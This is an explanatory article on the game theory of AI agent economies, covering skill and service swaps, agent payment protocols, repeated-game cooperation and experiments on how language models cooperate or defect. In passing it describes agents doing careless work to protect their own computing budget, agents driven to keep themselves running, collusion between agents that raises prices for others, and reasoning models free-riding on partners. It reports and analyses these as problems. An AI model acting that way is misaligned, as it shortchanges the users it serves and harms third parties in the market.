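# Game-Theoretic Dynamics of Economies of Self-Interested AI Agents

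## What personal agents trade and in what sense they are self-interested

An economy of AI agents consists of AI systems that buy, sell and exchange things with one another on behalf of different people. Each person, or user, has a personal agent, an AI system that acts for that user over time and has access to the user's accounts, information or money. Economists call someone in the user's position the principal. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps predict when such agents will deal with each other productively and when they will waste or destroy what they could have gained.

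Suppose Tom has moved to Lisbon and needs his lease translated into English. His agent is good at comparing insurance quotes. Ines's car insurance runs out on Friday, and her agent is good at legal translation. The two agents find each other through an online directory and agree to do each other's jobs. Each job takes about two dollars' worth of computing to do properly and almost none to do badly. Tom and Ines are asleep, so neither is supervising. Whether either job gets done properly depends on what each agent pursues and on the rules governing their exchange.

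### What agents trade

Ramesh Raskar, who leads a research project on agent networks at MIT, describes such an assistant in more detail in MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* A pre-diabetic 70-year-old woman in rural India wants to attend a festival in a nearby city. Her agent deals with other agents to buy the train ticket, bargain for a hotel within walking distance of a clinic and arrange a suitable menu.

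Raskar's traveller is imaginary, but some of what the example describes already exists. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent by Peter Steinberger, spread quickly in early 2026. It works through its user's usual messaging app, and people connect it to their private email and data. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) mentions an OpenClaw agent that bought its user a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' goods with each other without going back to the owners for approval.

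Agents also trade skills. A skill is a package of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability; for OpenClaw it is a zip file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The seller keeps the skill after a sale because the buyer gets a copy. People share skills through public registries such as OpenClaw's ClawHub; *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) also names Skills.Rest and the collection around Anthropic's Claude Code. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July, so growth had slowed sharply by summer. They also searched the skills' text for signs of privileged actions, such as running system commands or reading passwords, and found at least one in 85 percent of the readable skills. A match does not prove that the skill ever performs the action, and how much a skill can do depends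 on the permissions of the agent that loads it. Still, an agent that loads a stranger's skill may carry out its instructions with the user's access. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports a major September update to OpenClaw's skills, memory and collaboration features, among others.

Services have their own marketplaces. The crypto exchange OKX opened one, OKX AI, in June 2026. In one half, developers list agents with their services and prices; in the other, agents post tasks, choose another agent to do them and pay on delivery (The Block, *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid*, 2026). One service checks the security of a crypto wallet before a transaction, and another sells market data by the query (The Paypers, *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*). Developers can connect agents built with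 OpenClaw or Claude Code (Ramesh, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, 2026). Circle, a payments company, enlarged a similar marketplace in November (EconoTimes, *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace*).

All these purchases depend on a computing budget, the money or credit that pays for the models and servers an agent uses. An agent can spend this budget on its own work, use it to buy more computing, or in effect sell it by doing a job for someone else.

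Agents usually pay in tokens, which here means transferable digital units of account, not the units of text that language models process. Several companies have published protocols (shared technical rules) that let an agent pay without a person typing in card details. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists x402 from Coinbase, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and reports that x402 has by far the most traffic. OKX has a separate standard that is also named Agent Payments Protocol. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* describes it as covering negotiation as well as payment. Mastercard started a service for payments between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

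In an x402 purchase, the agent requests a paid item from a website. The site replies with its terms and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the price, normally in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. A go-between called a facilitator submits the signed authorisation to a blockchain, a public shared ledger, and pays the ledger's fee. Since neither the agent nor the site pays that fee, a purchase of a tenth of a cent makes sense.

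### How much of the trade is real

Free transactions are also easy to fake. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 280 days of x402 payments, ending on 23 June 2026, on Base, one of the two blockchains that carry most of them. They found 136.7 million payments worth 44.1 million dollars, or about 32 cents each. The usual signs of faked trade are signs of automation, which helped little here because honest customers are automated too. The researchers instead checked whether money ever left the group of wallets it came from. For 21 percent of the payments it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Those payments may be deceit or a company's internal bookkeeping, but neither would show one party buying from another. The closed loops held 54 percent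 of the value, which leaves at most 20.3 million dollars of independent trade. Only 187,861 dollars of that demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name. These two figures are far apart, and the current volume could be well above either because the data end a week before OKX AI opened. But the number of payments, which promoters like to quote, is nearly useless as a measure of adoption.

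Counts of agents are not much more reliable. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registers in which agents announce themselves and clients leave ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service, or about 12,000 agents in all. Most of the rest appear to be placeholders rather than impostors. Deception seems more common among the reviewers. The paper flagged between 59 and 91 percent of them, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated false identities, meaning extra accounts that one party creates to pass for independent participants. Moltbook, a message board for agents, had the same problem in its first week. An update to the post *36,000 AI Agents Are Now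 Speedrunning Civilization* said the registered agents were "probably mostly fake" because a simple loop could create any number of them.

### The swap as a game

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose a careful job by Ines's or Tom's agent costs that agent's user 2 dollars in computing and is worth 5 dollars to the user who receives it. A careless job costs nothing and is worth nothing. Each cell below gives Ines's result, then Tom's.

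| | Tom's agent is careful | Tom's agent is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines's agent is careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Ines's agent is careless** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The players are the parties that choose, here the two agents. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. For now, assume each agent's payoff is the dollars its user gets. If Tom's agent is careful, Ines's agent gets 5 by being careless and 3 by being careful. If Tom's agent is careless, Ines's agent gets 0 by being careless and −2 by being careful. Carelessness is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same is true for Tom's agent, so both agents are careless and get 0.

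That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If only one agent switched to careful work, its payoff would drop from 0 to −2. But moving from (0, 0) to (3, 3) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. Welfare, the sum of the users' payoffs, is 6 if both agents are careful, 3 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

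This kind of game is called a social dilemma. Each player gains by not cooperating, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Defecting means choosing the action that benefits oneself at the group's expense.

When two agents haggle over the price of a sale that will happen anyway, each dollar one user saves is a dollar the other loses. This is a zero-sum game, and no price is a Pareto improvement over another. At the opposite extreme are common-interest games, in which all players rank the outcomes identically. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) places the vast majority of real strategic interactions in this category, which also includes the swap.

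### Three sources of self-interest

A self-interested agent pursues one party's payoff and gives no weight to anybody else's. The table assumed that this party is the user. Such an agent is selfish only on its user's behalf, and making it more faithful to its user will not get the lease translated. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that serve their users well can still end up in conflict if the users' interests diverge. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later, which helps the user but leaves everyone else in town with nowhere to eat. Van der Schaar's *The Agent Network* proposes a whole economy of such agents, owned by people and organisations, and relies on contracts, reputation and mediation to align their incentives. This is the right kind of remedy for loyal agents because it changes the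 game they play. If Tom's and Ines's agents expected to trade every week, an agent that did a careless job today could cost its user 3 dollars a week from then on.

Self-interest can also come from a budget of the agent's own. Suppose Ines gives her agent a fixed sum for computing, the agent shuts down when the sum is gone, and it works only to stay running. Careful work then costs the agent 2 and careless work costs it 0, whatever Tom's agent does. The agent gives no weight to the quality of the insurance comparison Ines receives. Weekly trade gives it no reason to work carefully either, since it loses nothing when Tom's agent stops cooperating. This problem is between Ines and her own agent, and she or the developer can address it, for example by topping up the budget with a share of the value the agent brings in. With the numbers above, a share of more than 40 percent makes mutual careful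 work better for the agent than mutual careless work (the break-even point is 5 × 0.4 − 2 = 0). Carelessness is still dominant in a single swap, so fixing the agent's service to its user brings back the original dilemma, which needs its own remedy.

It is unclear how often deployed agents run under survival conditions of this sort. The closest experiment is AI-Work, the simulated labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. Its agents bid for jobs, train new skills and compete for resources over time, and the market shows patterns familiar from human labour markets.

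Finally, an agent may carry dispositions from its training that fit neither its user's interests nor its budget. Hammond and colleagues give vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking as examples, and trace such traits to human-written training data and competitive selection. They cite war games by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. Those models are now old, and a war game encourages escalation more than a request for an insurance quote does, so the result shows that such dispositions can occur, but not how common they are in trade.

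In the swap, a zero-sum disposition could mean that Ines's agent tries to maximise her payoff minus Tom's. Mutual careful work then scores 0 for it, the same as mutual careless work, so the prospect of future trade again gives it no incentive to work carefully. Changing the training or choosing another model might help. An agent could also be disposed to value the other user's money. If it valued each of the other user's dollars at more than 40 cents, it would work carefully in every case, because it would spend 2 dollars of its own user's money to give the other user 5. But it would lose its user 2 dollars each time it met an ordinary loyal agent, and Ines might reasonably replace it. This is one reason to doubt that good training alone can solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues add that a remedy that requires changing agents' objectives will probably fail where independent, self-interested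 companies build the agents.

The three cases look alike from the outside because Tom gets a bad translation in each, but an observer could tell them apart by varying the conditions. A loyal agent should respond to the prospect of further trade, and an agent that protects its budget should respond to a change in how its budget is filled. If neither change makes a difference, the model's training is the more likely cause.

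### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable in the first place.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Two agents that are both trying to get the last ticket don't have the same goal in this sense, because only one of them can get it. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training, even though both drivers had the goal of letting the ambulance through. Agents can avoid such failures by talking if there is time, because one agent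 can announce what it will do and the others have no reason to disbelieve it or to do anything else. In the swap, announcing "I will be careful" doesn't help, because carelessness is the better choice whether or not the announcement is true.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. This requires no hostility. Two careless jobs done overnight count as conflict, as do lawsuits and wars. Oddly, when only one agent is careless, the outcome in the table (−2 for one user and 5 for the other) lies on the frontier and so is not a conflict, because any change would leave the exploiter worse off. If the agents can pay each other, that outcome is no longer on the frontier. Two careful jobs create 6 dollars, and a side payment could divide this into 5.50 for the exploiter and 0.50 for the victim, leaving both better off. Payment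 protocols thus widen the range of bargains that agents can strike, provided that something makes the agents keep them.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others. If Ines's agent and a rival both sell translations and both keep their prices high, they solve a social dilemma between themselves, but everyone who needs a lease translated pays more. Whatever makes it in two agents' interest to cooperate can therefore also sustain a cartel.

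Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect conflict and collusion to fade, and greater ability may make both worse, because the tension lies in the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Their scheme deliberately excludes the alignment of a single system, so it does not cover an agent that fails its own user, like the one that saves its computing budget while Ines's insurance lapses. Such a failure can occur with no other agent present, but in a market it is easy to mistake for a conflict between users.

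## When two agents exchange skills: the incentive to withhold

Instead of doing each other's jobs, Ines's and Tom's agents could exchange the skills themselves. Ines's agent would send a copy of its legal-translation skill, and Tom's would send a copy of its skill for comparing insurance quotes. Although copying a file takes almost no resources, an agent may still have a reason to withhold its skill. Whether it does depends on the benefit b that a skill brings to the user who receives it and the cost c that giving it away imposes on the giver's user.

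### The one-off exchange

Suppose b > c > 0. The agents choose simultaneously whether to share or withhold, and sending a crippled or outdated version counts as withholding. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Ines's listed first.

| | Tom's agent shares | Tom's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines's agent shares** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Ines's agent withholds** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

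This is the same game as the swap of a translation for an insurance comparison, which had b = 5 and c = 2. Withholding is better by c whatever the other agent does, so it is dominant for any positive c. A larger b increases what the two users lose when both agents withhold, but doesn't make sharing more attractive.

When an agent gives away a copyable skill, c comes mostly from lost exclusivity, computing time and risk, and the copying itself adds little. If other people pay Ines's agent for translations, giving Tom's agent a copy creates a competitor, and Tom's agent can pass on further copies. A skill that works on Ines's machine may also need adapting and testing before it works on Tom's. The instructions may reveal something about Ines's clients or accounts, and Tom may blame Ines if the skill damages his files. The danger that a stranger's skill poses to the receiver lowers b rather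 than raising c.

For a skill that anybody can download from a public registry, c may be close to zero, and then the dilemma disappears. If Ines benefits when Tom has the skill, for example because their agents work on the same documents, c is negative and sharing is the dominant strategy. But a refusal to share isn't always a failure to cooperate. A copy may do little except move a dollar of business from Ines to Tom, in which case the two users have nothing to gain between them, although their customers may gain from the competition. If c is larger than b, sharing reduces the two users' combined welfare.

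### When the agents will meet again

Now suppose that after each exchange, the same two agents will have another with probability δ (delta), the continuation probability. Each agent shares until the other withholds once, then never shares again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

If both agents follow it, each user gets b − c in the first exchange, the same again with probability δ, again with probability δ², and so on. The expected total is (b − c)/(1 − δ). An agent that withholds gets b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good as betrayal if

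(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to **δ ≥ c/b**.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, or an average of two exchanges. At δ = 3/4, sharing is worth 4 in total and betrayal is worth 2. At δ = 1/4, sharing is worth 1.33, less than betrayal. Postponing the betrayal doesn't help, because the expected future is the same after every exchange. The threat is also credible, because once both agents have stopped sharing, neither gains by starting again alone.

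A grim trigger is a harsh rule for software that makes mistakes, since one corrupted file would end the relationship. If the agents instead stop sharing for three exchanges and then resume, the condition at these payoffs becomes δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.54, which is only slightly more than the grim trigger requires. Stopping for a single exchange would never deter betrayal, because the lost exchange is worth at most the one unit that the betrayer gained.

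An agent can provide a service, such as translating a lease, to the same partner every month, but it can give that partner its translation skill only once. For skills, then, δ is the probability that both agents will have something new to give. Two agents with one skill each are playing the one-off game, even if their users are old friends. Regular updates would discourage withholding, because an agent that withheld its own skill would lose access to later versions of its partner's, though the betrayed agent still couldn't take back the copy it had already sent.

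Cooperation breaks down if both agents know which exchange is the last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten. In the tenth there is no future cooperation to lose, so both withhold. Nothing that happens in the ninth can change the tenth, so both withhold in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier exchange. It also applies when the end is uncertain but the agents know an upper limit, because the reasoning can start there. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an error on this point. An earlier version had described a repeated game with a hidden length and a known maximum of 15 rounds, in which constant defection is the only outcome that survives backward induction. But the prompts had never mentioned the maximum, so the language models faced an open-ended game, and their average cooperation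 rates of 89 to 95 percent were compatible with equilibrium play.

Even when the exchange is open-ended, mutual withholding remains an equilibrium. If Tom's agent always withholds, sharing lowers Ines's payoff by 1 each time and brings her nothing. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but whether it happens depends on what the agents expect of each other. Suppose Ines's agent believes that Tom's follows the trigger strategy with probability p and otherwise always withholds. At δ = 3/4, following the trigger strategy has an expected payoff of 4p − (1 − p), and always withholding has one of 2p, so sharing is worthwhile only if p is at least 1/3. At δ = 9/10, a probability of 1/9 is enough. At the threshold of δ = 1/2, Ines's agent would have to be certain that Tom's follows the trigger strategy.

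### Will personal agents cooperate of their own accord?

Some people expect personal agents to cooperate without any special rules. A host's agent might ask the guests' agents about allergies before a dinner, or a group's agents might arrange a charter flight together instead of buying separate tickets. Unlike a bot built for one task, a personal agent is always online and deals with the agents of the same friends and colleagues for years, so networks of trust can form. Protocols for exchanging sensitive data and checking sources will exist anyway, because agents need them for routine work. People who don't want to entrust their whole lives to one large company will also run open models on their own weak machines, which gives friends' agents a reason to pool computing power.

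The dinner is an easy case. Everyone wants the guests to stay well, and mentioning an allergy takes almost no effort, so c is about zero and the agents need only a good protocol. The charter flight is mostly a coordination problem, since each traveller wants to join if enough others do. Pooled computing is harder, because each friend's agent would do best by drawing on the pool and contributing nothing.

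Where c is substantial, the argument works only if δ is at least c/b. A lasting relationship between an agent and its user doesn't guarantee that, because δ depends on the chance of meeting the same partner again. That chance may be well above 1/2 for the agents of two close colleagues, but it is about 1 percent in a market of 100 agents that meet at random. The partner must also be recognisable. If Tom's agent can betray Ines's and return under a new account, the threat to stop sharing won't deter it.

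The detection requirement is at least as demanding. In the derivation, each agent sees at once whether the other has withheld, but a translation skill that mishandles one clause in fifty looks fine until someone disputes the clause. If the partner detects a bad skill with probability q and never mistakes a good one for bad, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)). With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation needs an expected total of at least two exchanges if the partner always notices a bad skill, three if it notices half the time, and eleven if it notices one time in ten.

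To retaliate, agents must also remember what happened, but giving language models more memory doesn't reliably make them cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma (the standard name for the two-player game in the table) a model could see. Without explicit reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99 percent when it could see one past round to 25 percent when it could see 80. Three models from the Gemma and Llama families stayed at about 100 percent throughout. They cooperated just as much with no history, so their cooperation can't have depended on remembering the partner.

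Protocols and scarcity do less to encourage cooperation than claimed. A protocol carries messages and payments but doesn't by itself change b or c. Scarcity makes computing power more valuable to both giver and receiver, and if b and c both double, the threshold c/b stays the same. Pooling becomes easier when the friends need power at different times, because an owner gives up little by lending an idle machine. The case for spontaneous cooperation is therefore plausible for small groups of people who know each other, trade often and can check what they get, but weak for strangers in an open market.

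### What language models do when nothing is added

Real agents may not follow this logic. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested language models on almost the same exchange as the one above. Two players start with 100 points each, and each can either keep the points or give all 100 to the partner, who receives 200. The prompt described everything else as uncertain, including future interaction. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials for each model and compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

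| Developer and models | Gave, without reasoning | Gave, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 95 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

Reasoning models gave less in every family, but the size of the difference varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever gave even without reasoning, and Claude nearly always gave even with it. Some of the paired models also differ in more than reasoning. A cleaner test used only GPT-4o, in a public goods game where four players each decide whether to put 100 points into a pot, which is doubled and split equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when the prompt required 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its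 first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58 percent.

In a one-off game, withholding is the best choice for a self-interested agent, so these results could show that the reasoning models understood the game better. Repeated games are more informative. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups of four o1 models cooperated about 20 percent of the time throughout, and groups of four GPT-4o models earned more than five times as much. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. In preliminary one-off trials, o1 became somewhat more cooperative when the players started with more points, whereas the scarcity argument is that poverty leads agents to cooperate.

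Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round. The experimenters' program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally within each group. Each round, the agents could choose a group whose members can reward or punish one another, or one without sanctions. This choice gave the agents more help than Ines's and Tom's agents have. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and in 69 percent of cases it put in 5 tokens or fewer.

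Yet the results for o3-mini go against the paper's title. As reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Earnings fell, perhaps because the agents relied more on punishment, which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The high setting had only one run, so this is a weak counterexample, but it does suggest that "more reasoning means less cooperation" is too simple.

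Results from newer models confirm that. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and were lenient about defection, while extortionate partners often exploited the model and cooperated just enough to give it an incentive to cooperate. The models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. This is much closer to the conditional sharing that sustains cooperation than to GPT-4o's readiness to give or o1's refusal.

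The same study suggests that some of the older models' cooperation came from misunderstanding the game. de Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the three newer models cooperated 100 percent of the time.

The newer models behaved very differently in the last round. Facing a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in round 20 and Claude always cooperated, while Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Full backward induction would have led to defection from the start, but GPT-5.2 took only the first step, which was to defect in the last round. A trader that knows which model runs Ines's agent can easily exploit these differences by estimating whether a betrayal is coming and timing its own accordingly.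 The scripted partners followed fixed rules and never did this, so the experiment can't show how two such models would treat each other.

Models have also been poor at judging how likely a game is to continue. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) took an experiment previously run with human subjects and repeated it with six models, using continuation probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4. With the experiment's payoffs, a grim trigger can sustain cooperation only above about 0.54. As the probability rose, people cooperated in 9, 27 and 38 percent of choices, and the models in 33, 38 and 38 percent. When the prompt announced exactly one round, the models cooperated only 16 percent of the time, although that is the same game as one with a continuation probability of 0. The models seem to have reacted to the mention of further rounds and hardly at all to their likelihood. These figures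 average over large differences between models. In the games with a stated probability, Claude 3.5 almost always cooperated, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, even at 3/4.

In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model adapted to shorter expected games, defecting unconditionally once each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last. OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance of termination rose from 10 to 25 percent, the opposite of what the theory recommends. So a user can't assume that an agent will share when δ is high and withhold when it is low.

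### Agents that approach equilibrium

Agents might do better if they learned about each other over a long series of exchanges. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that when "reasonably reasoning" agents play an endlessly repeated game, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Such an agent starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponent may be following and updates them correctly after each move. In the long run, its plan is nearly the best reply to its own beliefs, at least along the course that play actually takes, though it may be wrong forever about what would have happened otherwise. The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs never rule out what the opponent in fact does, and it excludes certain games with no stable pure strategies.

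This guarantees stability, which isn't the same as cooperation. Two agents that withhold forever are in equilibrium and satisfy the theorem perfectly.

Kang's experiments show the difference. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played at least 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. From round 200 on, each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another. Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. In the first, the model answered directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded to that prediction. In the third, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a separate program simulated several long-term plans against that strategy and played the best one. All three methods scored 100 percent in rounds 190 to 200 on a measure that accepts any equilibrium, including mutual defection.

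In a second test, the prompt described a cooperative strategy with three rounds of retaliation and told each agent to expect it from the other. This time the planning agents followed the cooperative path 99.5 percent of the time, while both simpler kinds of agent did so 0 percent of the time. When the agents didn't know the payoffs and had to learn them from noisy results, the planning agents still followed it 73 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the agents that predicted one move ahead.

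The simpler agents had the same hint, so expecting cooperation was evidently not enough. Planning over future rounds made the difference, as the derivation of δ ≥ c/b would suggest, because an agent that looks only one move ahead doesn't account for the later loss that makes betrayal unprofitable. But the hint also mattered a good deal. It pushed p, the probability that the partner shares conditionally, towards 1, and the experiment doesn't show that planners would reach cooperation without it. Another limitation is the assumption that the list of strategies covers the opponent's. This is reasonable when both agents run the same program, but much less so when Ines's agent meets a stranger's. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agents take to settle down, so two agents with a dozen skills to exchange may finish long before they do.

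### The effect of telling an agent to maximise its points

Some of the withholding in such experiments may be obedience to instructions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents selfish goals and found that recent models, with or without reasoning, consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. Defection reveals little about a model's dispositions when the model has been told to maximise its own payoff.

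The instruction isn't necessary, however. Li and Shirado's prompts named no objective, and o1 still kept its points in 84 of 100 trials. The models may have inferred a goal from words such as "game" and "earn". In one trial with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o added, unprompted, a final step of ensuring self-interest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also deliberately left out any goal, but their prompts showed each agent's running total, and the sample history in their appendix includes the agent's rank. A rank may suggest that the aim is to beat the others rather than to earn as much as possible.

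Telling a model to maximise its points does not determine whether it cooperates, either. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two prompts for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs. Both tell the model to maximise its total points, but one labels the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), moralised wording of this kind raised cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates, from reconstructed published results for three models, that cooperation is 31 percentage points higher when a prompt presents a dilemma as sharing between friends than when it presents the same payoffs as business.

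An agent that maximises its user's points has to withhold in a one-off exchange, but in a repeated one it may do better by sharing if it counts the points over all rounds and expects its partner to reciprocate. None of these experiments varies only whether the agent is told to maximise points, so the size of that instruction's effect remains unknown. A user who asks for the best possible deal gives roughly that instruction. If Ines just asks her agent to swap skills with Tom's, the outcome may depend on which model she uses and on whether her request sounds like business or like a favour to a friend.

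## From pairs to populations: selection, specialisation and who trades with whom

In a market with thousands of users, Ines can see what other users' agents earn and replace her own with a copy of a more successful one. Withholding can then spread even if no agent changes its behaviour. The standard model of this is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become rarer.

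### Why sharers disappear

Suppose agents meet at random, in pairs, for the one-off exchange of skills with b = 2 and c = 1. A fraction x of them always share, and the rest always withhold. Each agent also earns 2 per round from other work, because the equation needs positive earnings. A sharer pays 1 and has a chance x of receiving 2, so it earns 1 + 2x on average. A withholder earns 2 + 2x, and the average over the whole population is 2 + x. The discrete replicator equation multiplies each strategy's share of the population by its relative earnings:

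**next share = current share × (strategy's earnings ÷ average earnings)**

For the sharers, the next share is x(1 + 2x)/(2 + x). Starting with 90 percent sharers, the population develops as follows.

| Round | Sharers | A sharer earns | A withholder earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 2.80 | 3.80 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 86.9% | 2.74 | 3.74 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 82.9% | 2.66 | 3.66 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 2.56 | 3.56 | 2.78 |
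| 5 | 64.3% | 2.29 | 3.29 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 17.5% | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.18 |

Withholders earn 1 more than sharers in every round, so the proportion of sharers keeps falling towards zero. By round 10, a withholder earns less than a sharer did at the start. More outside income slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If each agent earned 20 from other work, the proportion of sharers would fall only from 90 to 89.6 percent in the first round.

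The result changes if the same partners meet repeatedly. With a continuation probability of 3/4, agents that share until betrayed outearn withholders once they make up more than a third of the population. The result also changes if sharers tend to meet each other. Suppose an agent meets one of its own type with probability r and a random agent otherwise. Sharers then earn rb − c more than withholders, so they become more common if r exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 here.

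Several studies apply replicator dynamics to payoffs from games that language models played. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with different personas played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When they could communicate, selection favoured the benevolent cooperators. Without communication, the population could end up in several states, depending on where it started. Cooperation mechanisms can also turn selection against defectors, as Tewolde and colleagues found with contracts. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the agents that did best in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lost out in a game where players move around a grid to collect coins, so the winning type may depend on the game.

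### Users who copy their neighbours

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be selfish or collective. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. After the games, each user compared payoffs with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. Occasional random changes to these choices kept every option available.

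The groups played three games. In the public goods game, contributions are again doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from the lowest possible total (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

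| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective users, who earn a lot and attract imitators, but this mix almost never occurs in a group of 64. This is a form of the sorting that r measures above. Group size also changes the incentives in the public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.97 units.

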